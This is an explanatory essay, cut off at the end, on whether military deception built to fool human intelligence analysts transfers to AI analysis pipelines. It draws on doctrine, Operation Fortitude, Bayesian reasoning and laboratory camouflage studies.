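# Does deception that fools human intelligence analysts also fool AI analysis systems?

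## How deception works on human analysts, and what AI systems now do in their place

Military deception is the practice of deliberately misleading an opponent into acting, or failing to act, to the deceiver's advantage. For most of its history, the first to analyze the misleading evidence were people, such as scouts, interpreters of aerial photographs and intelligence officers. Machine learning systems, which are programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, now do much of this initial analysis. Some military writers hold that the old ruses will therefore stop working. Judging that claim requires understanding how the ruses affected people and how the new systems process the same evidence.

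Denial accompanies deception and means keeping true information from an opponent, for example by camouflage or radio silence. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a CIA-supported study, put this secret-keeping at the core of every deception, since a deceiver always has some truth to protect. They also distinguished deceiving from lying, because a liar whom nobody believes has still lied but has not deceived anyone. For a deception to succeed, in their view, the target must also act on the false belief, and the deceiver must gain from the action. They thought that people too often call a deception successful when the target has only believed it.

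Barton Whaley, a scholar of deception, sorted ruses by whether they hide something real or show something false. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project on disinformation, summarises his scheme as six tricks. To hide a real thing, one can mask it so that nobody notices it, repackage it as something else, or dazzle the observer with enough confusion to obscure it. To show a false thing, one can mimic something real, invent something new, or draw attention elsewhere, which Whaley called decoying. Most military writers use "decoy" more widely, for any false object or signal made to pass for a real one. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) describes how a planner would apply the scheme by studying the pattern that the real operation leaves, deciding what to remove or add, and then building a second pattern for a fictitious operation.

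Deceptions also differ in the state of mind they aim to produce. An ambiguity-increasing deception, which Daniel and Herbig call A-type, multiplies the possibilities until the target delays a decision or spreads forces thinly to cover everything. A misleading deception, or M-type, convinces the target of one wrong answer, so that it prepares for little else. The M-type can achieve more but is harder to carry out. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a field manual for planners, notes that it requires comprehensive information on the enemy's processes and intelligence systems. M-type deceptions also tend to turn into A-type ones, because a target that doesn't fully accept the wrong answer ends up confused.

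### The habits that deception exploits

Richards Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, used experimental psychology to explain why analysts fall for deception. Their evidence is ambiguous and arrives in small pieces, and their superiors want a judgement within two or three days. Experiments had found that the more ambiguous a stimulus is, the more people's expectations determine what they see in it, and that people who first see a blurred image go on misreading it after it sharpens. So an analyst who has followed a crisis from its unclear beginning may read it less accurately than a minister who comes to it late.

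This leads to the rule that planners repeat most often, that it is much easier to reinforce what a target already believes than to change it. The Army manual calls this Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general. Heuer thought that deceptions that follow it seldom fail.

Once people have formed a view, they interpret new evidence to fit it. Heuer's most extreme case concerns a German agent whom British intelligence had turned. The British tried to discredit him, hoping to make the other agents under their control look more trustworthy, but the Germans refused to believe he was disloyal, however blatant his behaviour. Impressions can also persist after the evidence for them has been discredited. In one experiment, subjects tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received scores unrelated to their performance. Even after the experimenters admitted this, subjects given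 high scores still thought they were good at the task, and those given low scores still thought they were bad at it.

People also put too much trust in sources that agree. They are more confident in a small body of consistent evidence than in a larger body with some contradictions. Once they judge a source to be 80% reliable, they tend to reason as if it were wholly reliable. Deception planners therefore want to control as many channels as possible. Each extra channel gives the target another chance to find the truth, but it makes the falsehood more believable if the deceiver can corrupt it. The Army manual calls this Jones' dilemma, after the British scientific intelligence officer R. V. Jones.

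Most of this rests on laboratory experiments, as Heuer acknowledged. He informally repeated several of them with groups of intelligence analysts, and analysts in his training courses broadly agreed that the same habits shaped their own work, but this evidence is only suggestive. Historical proof is hard to get because few records show that a particular habit caused a particular mistake. Heuer also described the opposite bias, in which analysts sometimes see deception where there was only confusion, because deception is such an orderly explanation.

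### Operation Fortitude South

The Allied plan to mislead Germany about the 1944 invasion of France exploited several of these habits at once. Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas point out in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the Allies could not hide nearly two million troops and several thousand ships in southern England. The Allies could still conceal where the troops were going. They knew from reconnaissance and intercepted communications that Hitler and his senior advisers expected a landing at the Pas de Calais, which offered a short crossing and good air cover. The planners set out to reinforce that expectation.

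Radio operators for real and fictitious units increased their traffic, as they would before a major operation. Allied troops built false headquarters and signal stations in south-east England, and laid out dummy equipment for German aircraft to photograph. Double agents supplied enough detail for German intelligence to assemble a complete but fictitious order of battle, the list of units in an army. The Allies gave command of this invented army to General George Patton, who the Germans assumed would play a major part in the real assault.

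When the Allies landed in Normandy, German commanders sent only local forces against them and kept their reserves near Calais for the main attack they expected there. Daniel and Herbig note that powerful forces were still waiting there six weeks later. The Germans had formed this belief themselves, and evidence from radio, photographs and agents then all supported it. The Normandy landings should have overturned it, but they looked like the diversion that the Allies had encouraged the Germans to expect.

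It is hard to know how much of the delay the deception caused. Daniel and Herbig admit that a ruse that confirms an existing belief is among the hardest to evaluate, since nobody can know whether the target would have gone on believing it anyway. They also place Fortitude only about three-quarters of the way from utter confusion to complete misdirection. German forces were concentrated at Calais, but Hitler and his generals kept others along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg as a precaution.

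### The commander as the target

U.S. doctrine concludes from cases like this one that a deception should target the thinking of the enemy commander who has the authority to take the desired action. The enemy's intelligence system is, in the Army manual's words, "normally not the target; rather, it is a primary conduit". A conduit is any pathway by which information reaches the commander, and a filter is any point on that pathway that combines, condenses or slants the information. *JP 3-13.4*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for all the U.S. services, calls a conduit simple if it has no filter and complex if it has one or more, since filters can change a report's content, add context or delay the report.

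This principle, which the manuals call focus, is one of six. Under the other five, the plan must lead to a specific decision and not just a belief, one headquarters must control it, few people may know of it, its timing must allow for the enemy's delays in collecting and analysing evidence, and planners must build it into the operation from the start. NATO's *AJP-3.10.2* (2023) covers similar ground with more attention to the target. It tells planners to seek a change in behaviour, reinforce existing beliefs, target the decision-maker, use several channels, and hide what is real while revealing what is false. The story must be credible, consistent and feasible to carry out, and the enemy must be able to verify it in the time available. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, observe that the NATO list does not require central control, as the American one does.

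A footnote in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Operations Security and Deception*, which Britain withdrew in April 2026 as no longer current, defines a decision-maker as "a person or artificial intelligence" with responsibility for decisions in the opponent's hierarchy. This definition does not cover most military AI. A program that sorts satellite pictures, for example, makes no such decisions. In the American vocabulary it is a filter, which a deceiver has to get past to reach a person. Ryan and Singer describe the aim of deception more loosely, as now being to fool the human mind, the machines that people rely on, or both.

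### From sensor to commander

Daniel and Herbig described the target of a deception as a chain of people. Monitors collected information, analysts evaluated it, gatekeepers chose what to pass on, and a leader decided. A false signal could arrive intact, or someone along the way could garble, misread, discard or miss it. Software now does part of the work at several of these points. Armed forces keep many of the details secret, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues say that some of *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), their survey of what military systems do, is educated guesswork. But the general shape of an analysis pipeline is clear enough to follow with an example. Suppose an army parks some rocket launchers at the edge of a wood.

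A satellite camera picks up light reflected from the launchers, a thermal camera detects their heat, radar detects the echo from their metal, and a receiver picks up any radio emissions. The launchers' signature is everything about them that a sensor can measure, including their routine.

A detector, a machine learning model that finds and labels objects, then searches the data. For the photograph, it might output a box around a patch of pixels, the label "rocket launcher" and a score. Other models do similar work on radio signals, intercepted calls and social media posts.

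Sensor fusion software combines the results. It checks whether the object boxed in the photograph, the radar echo and the radio emissions come from the same place at the same time, and typically raises its score if they do. Human analysts also give weight to agreement between sources, but in the software, engineers set that weight in advance or a model learns it from data.

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, may turn the fused data into a paragraph for a briefing. Wood and colleagues say only that companies advertise this use. They also describe MetaConstellation, a product of the U.S. software company Palantir. Palantir says the product alerts users when the data meet conditions they have set and answers questions asked in plain English.

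The analyst reads the summary and may open the original images, reject the report or pass it on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect that choice. The commander at the end of the pipeline may receive only a symbol on a map and a line of text, and then decides whether to fire, move or wait. The commander does not have to look at the original images, and on a busy day the analyst may not look at them either.

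### How a detector learns, and how it errs

A detector starts out as a large set of adjustable numbers that can't yet identify anything. Developers collect thousands of images, and people draw a labelled box around every launcher, lorry and tank in them. The program processes an image and outputs its own boxes and labels. A formula measures how far these are from the human ones, and the training procedure changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch. After many repetitions, the mismatch is small. Developers then test the detector on labelled images they kept out of the training.

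The program learns to recognise launchers without being given a definition, by relying on whatever features of the training images went along with the label. These may be the tubes on the vehicle, the tracks in the mud behind it, or the sort of ground on which launchers happened to stand when photographed. A feature that an observer, human or machine, uses to reach a judgement is called a cue, and a detector's cues may differ from the ones a photo interpreter would name.

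The score usually lies between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, say 0.6, and the detector reports only what scores above it. It can report a target that is not there (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). Lowering the threshold finds more targets but produces more false positives, and raising it does the reverse. When targets are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false reports than correct ones. In a hypothetical search of 100,000 squares of ground, 100 hold a launcher. A detector that finds 90 of the launchers and wrongly flags one in a thousand empty squares will produce 90 correct reports and about 100 false ones.

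A deceiver tries to cause these errors, using decoys to produce false positives and camouflage to produce false negatives. Whaley's showing and hiding therefore still describe the aims, even if the methods change. Enough decoys might lead the operator to raise the threshold, and real launchers with middling scores would then drop out of the reports. Magruder's principle is harder to apply, because a detector of this kind does not model where an invasion will come. If two photographs are identical, it gives a dummy tank the same score at Calais as at Cherbourg.

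### What is in use in 2026

The best-documented pipeline is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the U.S. military to combine data streams and intelligence for commanders. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told a conference that Maven had helped U.S. forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. This figure comes from an official praising the system and doesn't show how many of the targets were correctly identified, but it does suggest how little time a person could have spent on each.

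*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that, according to the same official, Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier data-analysis systems. Wider licensing took effect on 1 October, and *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) connects this with the Marines' plan to give more of their people accounts. The Pentagon also uses large language models on classified material. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a hurried change of supplier and the first wide deployments of leading models tuned for military use.

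Other countries are also adopting AI decision support. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) names Russia, China and Israel, and mentions reports that Iran used commercial models to find and target U.S. bases.

### Three questions about transfer

A deception made for human analysts transfers to an AI system if it has the same effect on that system without being redesigned. "The same effect" can mean several things, and much disagreement arises because people don't specify which they mean.

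"Also fool" can mean that the same ruse fools both the analyst and the model. A laboratory can settle this for a given model and set of pictures by photographing a rubber tank, running the detector, and checking whether the score clears the threshold.

Fooling an analysis system can mean getting a falsehood through the whole pipeline. Even if the detector labels a rubber decoy a tank, the fusion software may drop it because the thermal camera found no warm engine, or an analyst may wonder why it has not moved for nine days. Testing this requires the full chain of sensors, software and people, which armies seldom let outsiders access.

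"Fooled" can also mean that the commander decides differently, the only result that U.S. and NATO doctrine counts as success. Under the Joint Chiefs' manual, planners ask whether the target sees the deceptive event, concludes that it is valid, and acts as a result. These steps were written with people in mind, but they make much the same distinctions.

Fooling a detector is neither necessary nor sufficient for a deception to succeed. A detector that accepts every rubber tank as real does not help the deceiver if the enemy commander has no reserves to send after them. If German intelligence had had a detector in 1944 that rejected every dummy in south-east England, it would have produced no information about General Patton, and Hitler would still have expected the landing at Calais.

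## The arguments for and against transfer

Most of those who argue that deception does not transfer are military officers and defence researchers, and they rely more on reasoning than on tests. Ratto and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a research centre that works for the U.S. government, hold that deception will have to subvert machine reasoning rather than human reasoning. Strom (2021), in *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a thesis for the Marine Corps staff college, argues from infantry tactics. Troops fire at an enemy partly to frighten him into keeping his head down, but an autonomous weapon feels no fear. Strom cites Sun Tzu's remark that war is deception and concludes that armies will have to master "the art of deceiving machines".

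In Military Review, a U.S. Army journal, Stephan Pikner (2021) imagined an opponent in 2035 whose software combines many kinds of data about American units. A unit that cuts its radio emissions may gain almost nothing, because the opponent can still detect its heat or find its contracts with local businesses or its soldiers' social media posts. Pikner thinks hiding completely from such a system will be "almost impossible", because it will detect something and a well-trained model will work out the rest. Askew and Salinas likewise write that commanders can no longer rely on traditional methods like hiding troop movements or equipment. They want planners to fool both the enemy commander and the algorithms that inform the commander's decisions.

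A 2022 essay in *Proceedings*, the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute, considers how ships might hide from algorithms. It predicts that people will spend more time checking the software's output than looking at the images. People may therefore never notice a ship that the software fails to recognise.

Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, proposes that deception target "the entire automated chain of sensing, classification, and decision" as well as the enemy commander. Maurin fought in Ukraine and has since founded a company that makes decoys, which gives Maurin a commercial interest in the idea. Maurin acknowledges, however, that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". The ruse Maurin observed worked on people. At Pokrovsk in January 2025, Maurin made a fake radio call for help from a trench that the unit thought the Russians might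 have taken. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker there to check.

These writers claim that the old means of deception won't fool machines, at least not without redesign, but none of them thinks that machines are hard to fool. Pikner wants U.S. forces to spoof an opponent's targeting software, and the *Proceedings* essay calls machine learning systems more brittle than many people think. Their position differs from an older prediction that better sensors would end deception altogether. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, quote Admiral William Owens's forecast that U.S. commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone", and observe that two decades of progress had not brought this about.

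Those who argue against transfer say that machines lack the human biases that deception exploits, rely on different cues, and process more kinds of data. They tend to treat these three premises as one, but each could be true without the others.

### Human biases

A detector that processes each image separately scores a clear photograph the same way whether or not a blurred one came first. Heuer's experimental subjects, by contrast, kept misreading the clear image after starting with a blurred one. A deception planner who relies on the enemy's reluctance to revise earlier judgements therefore gains nothing from this part of the pipeline.

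Other parts of an AI system may still contain expectations. Jacob Simpson, writing in 2020 for The Forge, an Australian defence website, considered software that predicts what an enemy will do next. Its developers need examples of the enemy's behaviour, but they have no data from a future war. They will have to simulate it using intelligence assessments and beliefs about the enemy, and the software will learn those beliefs. If German staff officers had trained such a program in 1943 on invasions they had made up, most of those invasions would have landed near Calais, and Magruder's principle would have applied to the program about as well as to the officers.

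Some other human weaknesses have counterparts in software. The CIA's list of deception maxims, which Ryan and Singer reproduce, includes susceptibility to conditioning. A target that has watched the same harmless activity many times stops reacting to it. Simpson describes a similar weakness in software that keeps learning from live data. If unusual activity builds up slowly enough, the software starts to classify it as normal, and intruders already exploit this in programs that protect computer networks. But Simpson's broader argument about military systems is theoretical, and the system he discusses was still only planned when he wrote.

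Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) reports that the Chinese military's newspaper has similarly warned China's own commanders against becoming dependent on technology and amplifying "bias baked into training data".

If deceiving means causing a false belief, it may be impossible to deceive a program, because a program may not have beliefs. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) points out that computer scientists have widened the definition for this reason. It adopts the one used by Whaley and his co-author Bell, "the distortion of perceived reality", which does not specify who or what perceives that reality.

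Pikner notes that people can place ambiguous evidence in context, while machine learning depends more heavily on the measurable data it is given. An analyst who knows that a division has no fuel may distrust a photograph of its tanks on the move, but a detector that receives only the photograph has no reason to. Lacking a human bias therefore does not make the detector hard to fool. The premise that machines lack these biases also holds much less well for software that forecasts an enemy's plans than for a simple detector.

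### Other cues

The *Proceedings* essay gives a hypothetical example. A model trained on pictures of ships might learn that destroyers and aircraft carriers have grey hulls, while container ships are black, blue or green. A navy could then repaint a destroyer, and the model would mistake it for a container ship, though no sailor would.

UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) describes Russian military trucks with zebra stripes, which their crews hope will stop AI models from recognising them. Todd Humphreys of the laboratory explains that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data, so a model may not recognise them. The stripes would not stop a soldier from recognising the truck.

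In both examples, the disguise fools a machine but not a person. The case against transfer needs evidence of the opposite, a ruse that fools a person but not a machine. Either result could occur if people and machines rely on different cues, but evidence that stripes confuse a detector does not show that a rubber tank would fail to fool one. Laboratory work on adversarial patches, which are printed patterns computed to make a detector miss or mislabel an object, doesn't show this either.

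There are also reasons to expect the cues to overlap. A detector learns what a launcher looks like from images in which people have drawn boxes around launchers. If those people mistook a few rubber launchers for real ones, the detector learns their mistake. A later essay in The Forge explains that in the common type of image-recognition network, early layers pick out simple features such as edges, and deeper layers combine these into complex objects such as vehicles. The builder of a dummy tank also copies the edges and shapes of a real one. If the copy is good enough, neither a person nor a detector can tell it from a real tank in a photograph.

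A decoy may even need less realism to fool a machine than to fool an analyst. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that weapons with automatic threat recognition, together with cheap drones and precise missiles, create a need for "good enough medium-fidelity decoys". That makes sense if such weapons check only a few cues and have little time to do so, although the need for large numbers of decoys would also favour cheaper, less realistic ones.

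The overlap between the cues will vary from one model to another, so it has to be measured, which the deceiver usually can't do. The *Proceedings* essay acknowledges that a navy will have no access to the enemy's model or its outputs, and will have to test its disguises on its own best guess at that model.

### More kinds of data

Pikner's argument about combined sensors is the most persuasive part of the case because it doesn't depend on a quirk of the software. A camouflage net that blocks light doesn't hide radio signals. Pikner also cites an estimate that it would take eight million people to analyse the images of the globe collected over the next twenty years, so only automation could use them all.

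But the premise is more about sensors than about machines. More sources make deception harder whether people or machines analyze them. Human analysts also combine sources, as the Germans did in 1944, and Pikner says that staffs still did this largely by hand in 2021.

They also affect hiding and showing differently. One leak is enough to expose a hidden unit, but one missing signature is weaker evidence against a decoy, because real units often lack a signature too, such as when an engine is cold or a radio is off. This may be why Pikner, who has almost given up on hiding, recommends producing false positives. He would amplify the signatures of decoy units and keep substituting simulated signatures for those of real ones, until the enemy has more apparent targets than it can handle. He insists that the false signatures must agree across sensors, since a decoy that fools only one kind of sensor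 will do little.

Having more data also means deciding which data to believe. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Edward Geist's book on AI and nuclear war, Lin (2025) explains that Geist doubts computers can lift the fog of war partly because some of the data will be wrong, either because sensors are faulty or because the enemy planned it. To make sense of the data, an analyst or a program needs a theory of what to ignore or discount. The data can't supply this theory, because any data used to build it would be equally doubtful. A wrong theory would make the result less reliable.

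Geist's other reason is the amount of computation required. Many possible battlefields fit any given set of sensor readings. Additional readings rule some of these out, but in the hardest cases each one also increases the computation needed faster than anyone can add computing power. Lin points to two limits on this argument. It applies to the worst possible battlefield, and most real ones may be easier. A program can also find an approximate answer with much less computation, provided its designers have made sound simplifying assumptions. A deceiver can then attack those assumptions.

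### The person at the end of the pipeline

Supporters of transfer can reply that a person still makes the decision, which is true of most of the systems under discussion. Pikner's imagined opponent uses software to produce "targeting proposals for human decision-makers". Human command remains the baseline in China as well, according to Defense One. If the commander keeps the old preconceptions, a ruse that reaches the commander can still exploit them.

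Modern War Institute's *Deceive or Die*, by the Special Forces officer Charlie Phelps, builds on this. Phelps accepts that hiding the presence of forces is increasingly difficult, but argues that an army can still hide their purpose, their capabilities and its own intentions. For example, a satellite can show how many ships are in a harbour, but someone has to infer where they will sail, and may already have firm ideas about the answer. Small Wars Journal (2025) similarly argues that people who think drones have ended deception overlook how vulnerable an opponent's decision-making is.

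One weakness in this reply is that the person may never see the evidence. A dummy tank designed to fool a photo-interpreter can't do so if a detector has already discarded the picture. People then judge only what the software passes on, and they don't judge it neutrally. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes automation bias, an over-reliance on software, from algorithm aversion, a premature distrust of its recommendations. An over-reliant commander will accept a false report that has got past the software, while a distrustful one may reject a true report.

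Askew and Salinas suggest making an enemy's users distrust their AI by flooding it with false signals and unfamiliar data. Simpson thinks a single successful deception might permanently damage an enemy's trust in its system. That seems optimistic, since armies have kept using human intelligence services after setbacks far worse than a single failure.

### Ambiguity that defeats people and machines

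Geist and Blumenthal, by contrast, expect AI to help the hider more than the finder. Their main example is deception that increases ambiguity.

The argument starts from generative adversarial networks, a technique in which one program produces fakes, another tries to spot them, and each improves in response to the other. People had used it to make convincing pictures of faces of people who don't exist. It also produced an image, widely shared in 2019, that looks at first like an ordinary room full of things but contains nothing anyone can name. The picture "does not make any sense to either humans or machines". An adversarial example is different, because a person can usually still see what it shows.

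Geist and Blumenthal ask whether an army could do the same to a battlefield, using decoys, fake radio traffic and careful arrangements of real equipment. If it could, very expensive sensors would collect data that neither software nor analysts could interpret. Programs that detect fakes would not help much, since they need genuine examples for comparison, and the army could add artificial oddities to its genuine radio traffic. Geist and Blumenthal call an automated planner for such deception a "fog of war machine". It would have complete data about its own side, while the enemy worked from noisy and possibly false data. Any method of combining those data depends on built-in assumptions, and if the assumptions are wrong, even a superintelligent AI will reach wrong conclusions.

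Geist later developed the idea in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, the book that Lin reviewed. In another review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) describes what Geist calls engineered multistability, which means arranging a situation so that it has several reasonable interpretations, none of which the enemy can quickly confirm or rule out.

None of these works shows that the method would succeed in the field. An armoured division would be much harder to make puzzling than a picture on a screen, because it has to move and refuel while many sensors watch it over several days. The argument also doesn't extend to deceptions like Fortitude, which made the enemy confident of one wrong answer. War on the Rocks notes that this kind of deception depends on knowing the target's existing biases. Confusing an enemy may also backfire, for instance if the enemy responds by firing at everything.

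Geist and Blumenthal's argument undermines the assumption that an effective ruse can fool humans or machines but not both. If the evidence fits several explanations equally well, neither a human nor a machine can pick the right one from that evidence alone. The argument isn't quite a defence of transfer, though, because they have in mind new ruses that AI would help to design.

### Techniques and principles

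Askew and Salinas support both sides of this dispute. They dismiss hiding troops and equipment as unworkable, but conclude that "the essential principles" behind Hannibal's and the Allies' deceptions "remain the same". At Cannae in 216 BCE, the Romans could see virtually all of Hannibal's army, but he hid the purpose of its arrangement. He put weaker troops in the centre, the Romans attacked there as he expected, and his stronger forces closed in from the sides.

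Ryan and Singer also find the old maxims applied in Ukraine. Before the 2024 Kursk offensive, the Ukrainians encouraged Russia and their own allies to keep believing that Ukraine could not attack on a large scale.

So part of the disagreement arises because one side is discussing techniques and the other principles. A person can consistently believe that a canvas tank is now useless and that reinforcing a belief is still easier than changing it. The principles are broad enough to still apply after almost any change in equipment, which also makes them hard to test. "Control what the enemy sees" would remain good advice even if every decoy in service stopped working tomorrow. Askew and Salinas's fundamental principle, that adversaries trust intelligence that fits their existing biases, is about people, so applying it to software takes an extra argument, such as Simpson's about training data.

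### An example with odds

A small calculation with invented numbers can combine the premises. The approach has a precedent in Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which includes an appendix on camouflage and deception from a Bayesian perspective.

Suppose an observer finds what looks like a rocket launcher, in an area where four out of five such objects have turned out to be real. The prior odds that this one is real are 4 to 1, or 80%. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio:

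odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if real ÷ probability of the evidence if a decoy)

A decoy with a perfect shape looks exactly like a launcher in a photograph. The photograph is equally probable whether the object is a decoy or a launcher, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds therefore stay at 4 to 1, or 80%, for both a human photo-reader and a detector.

The observer then gets a thermal camera, which finds no engine heat. Suppose 90% of decoys are cold, as are the 9% of real launchers whose crews switched off the engine some time ago. A decoy is then ten times as likely as a real launcher to show no heat. The odds that the object is a real launcher fall to 0.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29%. An analyst looking at the thermal image should reach the same figure as a program.

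The deceiver responds by putting a heater in the decoy. If the observer knows that the enemy's decoys are now warm as often as its launchers, heat no longer distinguishes them, so the ratio returns to 1 and the probability to 80%. An observer who doesn't know about the heaters still thinks that 91% of real launchers and only 10% of decoys give off heat, so they multiply the odds by 9.1 and end up about 97% sure that the decoy is a real launcher. The extra sensor has made the decoy more convincing than it was in the photograph alone. This is a numerical example of Jones' dilemma, and of Lin's point that more data can do harm when the observer has a wrong theory of which data to trust.

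| What the decoy reproduces | What the observer checks | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Shape | 1 | 80% |
| Shape | Shape and heat | 1/10 | 29% |
| Shape and heat | Shape and heat, knowing about the heaters | 1 | 80% |
| Shape and heat | Shape and heat, not knowing about the heaters | 9.1 | 97% |
| Shape, but no tracks in the mud | Shape and tracks | 1/3 | 57% |

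The last row covers the premise about other cues. A detector has learned to look for tracks behind the vehicle, which the human photo-reader ignores, and decoys are three times as likely as real vehicles to have no tracks. The detector's estimated probability that the vehicle is real drops to 57%, while the person's stays at 80%, although both have the same photograph. Geist and Blumenthal's argument also fits, because a thermal camera can't help a person or a detector tell real launchers from decoys if the army lets both go cold equally often.

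Deceivers have long known to add the cues a decoy would otherwise lack. Phelps describes how Serbian forces in 1999 built decoys from wood and canvas, then used household heaters, burning tyres and small fuel cans to imitate warm engines. Maurin describes Russian decoy drones made of foam or wood that carry a lens to give them a radar return close to that of an armed drone.

The calculation is simplified. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the cues are independent given whether the object is real. A detector's score often doesn't match the true probability, and people are bad at this kind of calculation. In this model, though, whether a ruse transfers depends on which cues it controls, not on whether the observer is human. For example, a decoy that reproduces only an object's shape will fool software that has only a photograph, but not a sergeant with a thermal camera.

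## Laboratory tests of camouflage and decoys made for human eyes

Researchers can measure how much human and machine cues overlap by showing the same camouflaged targets to people and to an image model, then comparing which targets are hard for each. They have published only a few small tests of this kind with military targets. The results agree that camouflage that slows people down also tends to lower a detector's scores, which would not be expected if deception did not transfer from people to machines.

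### Soldiers in camouflage

The most direct comparison is *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* (2025), by researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that does defence work, and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. They compared six people with YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast and easily obtained detector. Two of the six had co-written the paper, and none had a military background. The researchers pasted a picture of a man in a camouflage suit into photographs of a sandy, bushy landscape and of a city. The suit took its colours from one of the two scenes, and was either a single average colour or had a fractal pattern, an irregular mottling with the same statistical structure as natural scenery.

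For 64 of these pictures, the observers pressed a key as soon as they found the man, then showed how far from him they could look and still recognise him out of the corner of an eye. The detector gave each picture a score for "person". People took longer over the pictures that the detector scored low, with a rank correlation of −0.65 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation with recognition from the corner of the eye was 0.76, so the detector's ranking accounts for a little under 60% of the variation in the human ranking. Matching the suit's colours to the scene lowered the detector's average score from 0.77 to 0.63, and people took about a fifth of a second longer to find the man among the bushes.

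The researchers repeated the test with 14 frames from a film of a person walking through a wood in Dutch army camouflage. The correlation with recognition fell to 0.58, and the correlation with search time was no longer significant. They attribute this to the small number of trials and a target that was too easy to find, since people found the walker in under three-quarters of a second in every frame.

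These correlations show that people and the detector found similar pictures hard, but not that the camouflage defeated both. The suits slowed people down, but in about 1,500 trials with the pasted pictures, people failed to locate the man only four times. The detector's average score for the fractal suits was 0.55, so an operator with a threshold of 0.6 would probably have missed many of them. The observers knew that every picture contained a man, which gave them an advantage over an analyst looking at a wood that seems empty. *Anabranch Network for Camouflaged Object Segmentation* (2021) points out that people easily miss a camouflaged object when they have no reason to expect one, but can find it by scanning the whole image once they know it is there.

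The detector's results differed most from people's for a fractal suit with dark, high-contrast patches. In the city scene, the detector's score for this suit rose as the man got further away, whereas scores usually fell with distance. The researchers suggest that at close range the patches made an arm or a leg seem missing. The detector apparently works only when most of a body is visible, while a person can recognise a man from a small part of his body. The detector also missed the man when he squatted. In these cases, traditional camouflage worked better on the detector than on people.

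Troscianko, Lown and colleagues (2013) found in *Defeating Crypsis* that disruptive patterns, which break up an outline, hid targets most successfully from people searching a touch screen. Software seems to respond to these patterns differently. In *The effect of contrast in camouflage patterns on detectability by human observers*, Heinrich and Selj (2015) compared people with CAMAELEON, a program for evaluating camouflage, and found signs that the two responded differently to high-contrast patches at the target's edge. Heinrich and Selj (2017) again found, in *Evaluation of camouflage pattern performance of textiles by human observers and CAMAELEON*, that the program's results for disruptive patterns did not match those of observers.

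A much larger study used animals. Karimi Monsefi, Meyarian and colleagues (2026), in *SeamCam*, showed 94 people pairs of pictures and asked which animal was better camouflaged, collecting 2,390 answers. They compared these with a score computed from a detector. The detector receives the name of the animal and proposes up to seven places where it might be, and a second program traces an outline in each. The score then depends on the combination of outlines that best matches the real animal:

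camouflage score = 1 − (area shared by the outlines and the animal ÷ area covered by either)

For example, if the best combination has an overlap of 0.7, the camouflage score is 0.3. The score agreed with people's choices 78.82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that people and detectors find similar scenes difficult. However, the calculation uses the correct answer to choose among the outlines, so it measures the most the detector could have found, which may be more than the detector would report. Animal camouflage also evolved to fool predators, so it is only a rough stand-in for camouflage that people designed to fool people.

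Both teams wanted a cheap substitute for human observers, so they had a reason to look for agreement with human results. Duijnhouwer (2026) is more cautious, warning in *Hiding in Plain Parameters*, a design thesis written with TNO, that automated evaluations may not reflect human perception.

### How training on camouflage changes the result

A detector trained only on uncamouflaged vehicles does much worse on camouflaged ones. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained one on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They then tested it on 303 real photographs of seven of these types under branches, nets or multi-spectral covers, which are designed to defeat heat sensors and other instruments as well as eyes. The detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how accurately it labels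 vehicles and places boxes around them, fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones.

The researchers then used an image-editing model to add camouflage to some of the training pictures and retrained the detector. For comparison, they trained another version on pictures with plain black bars across them.

| Test photographs | Trained without camouflage | Trained with black bars | Trained with synthetic camouflage |
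|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 62.6 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 68.5 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral | 75.4 | 71.2 | 70.9 |

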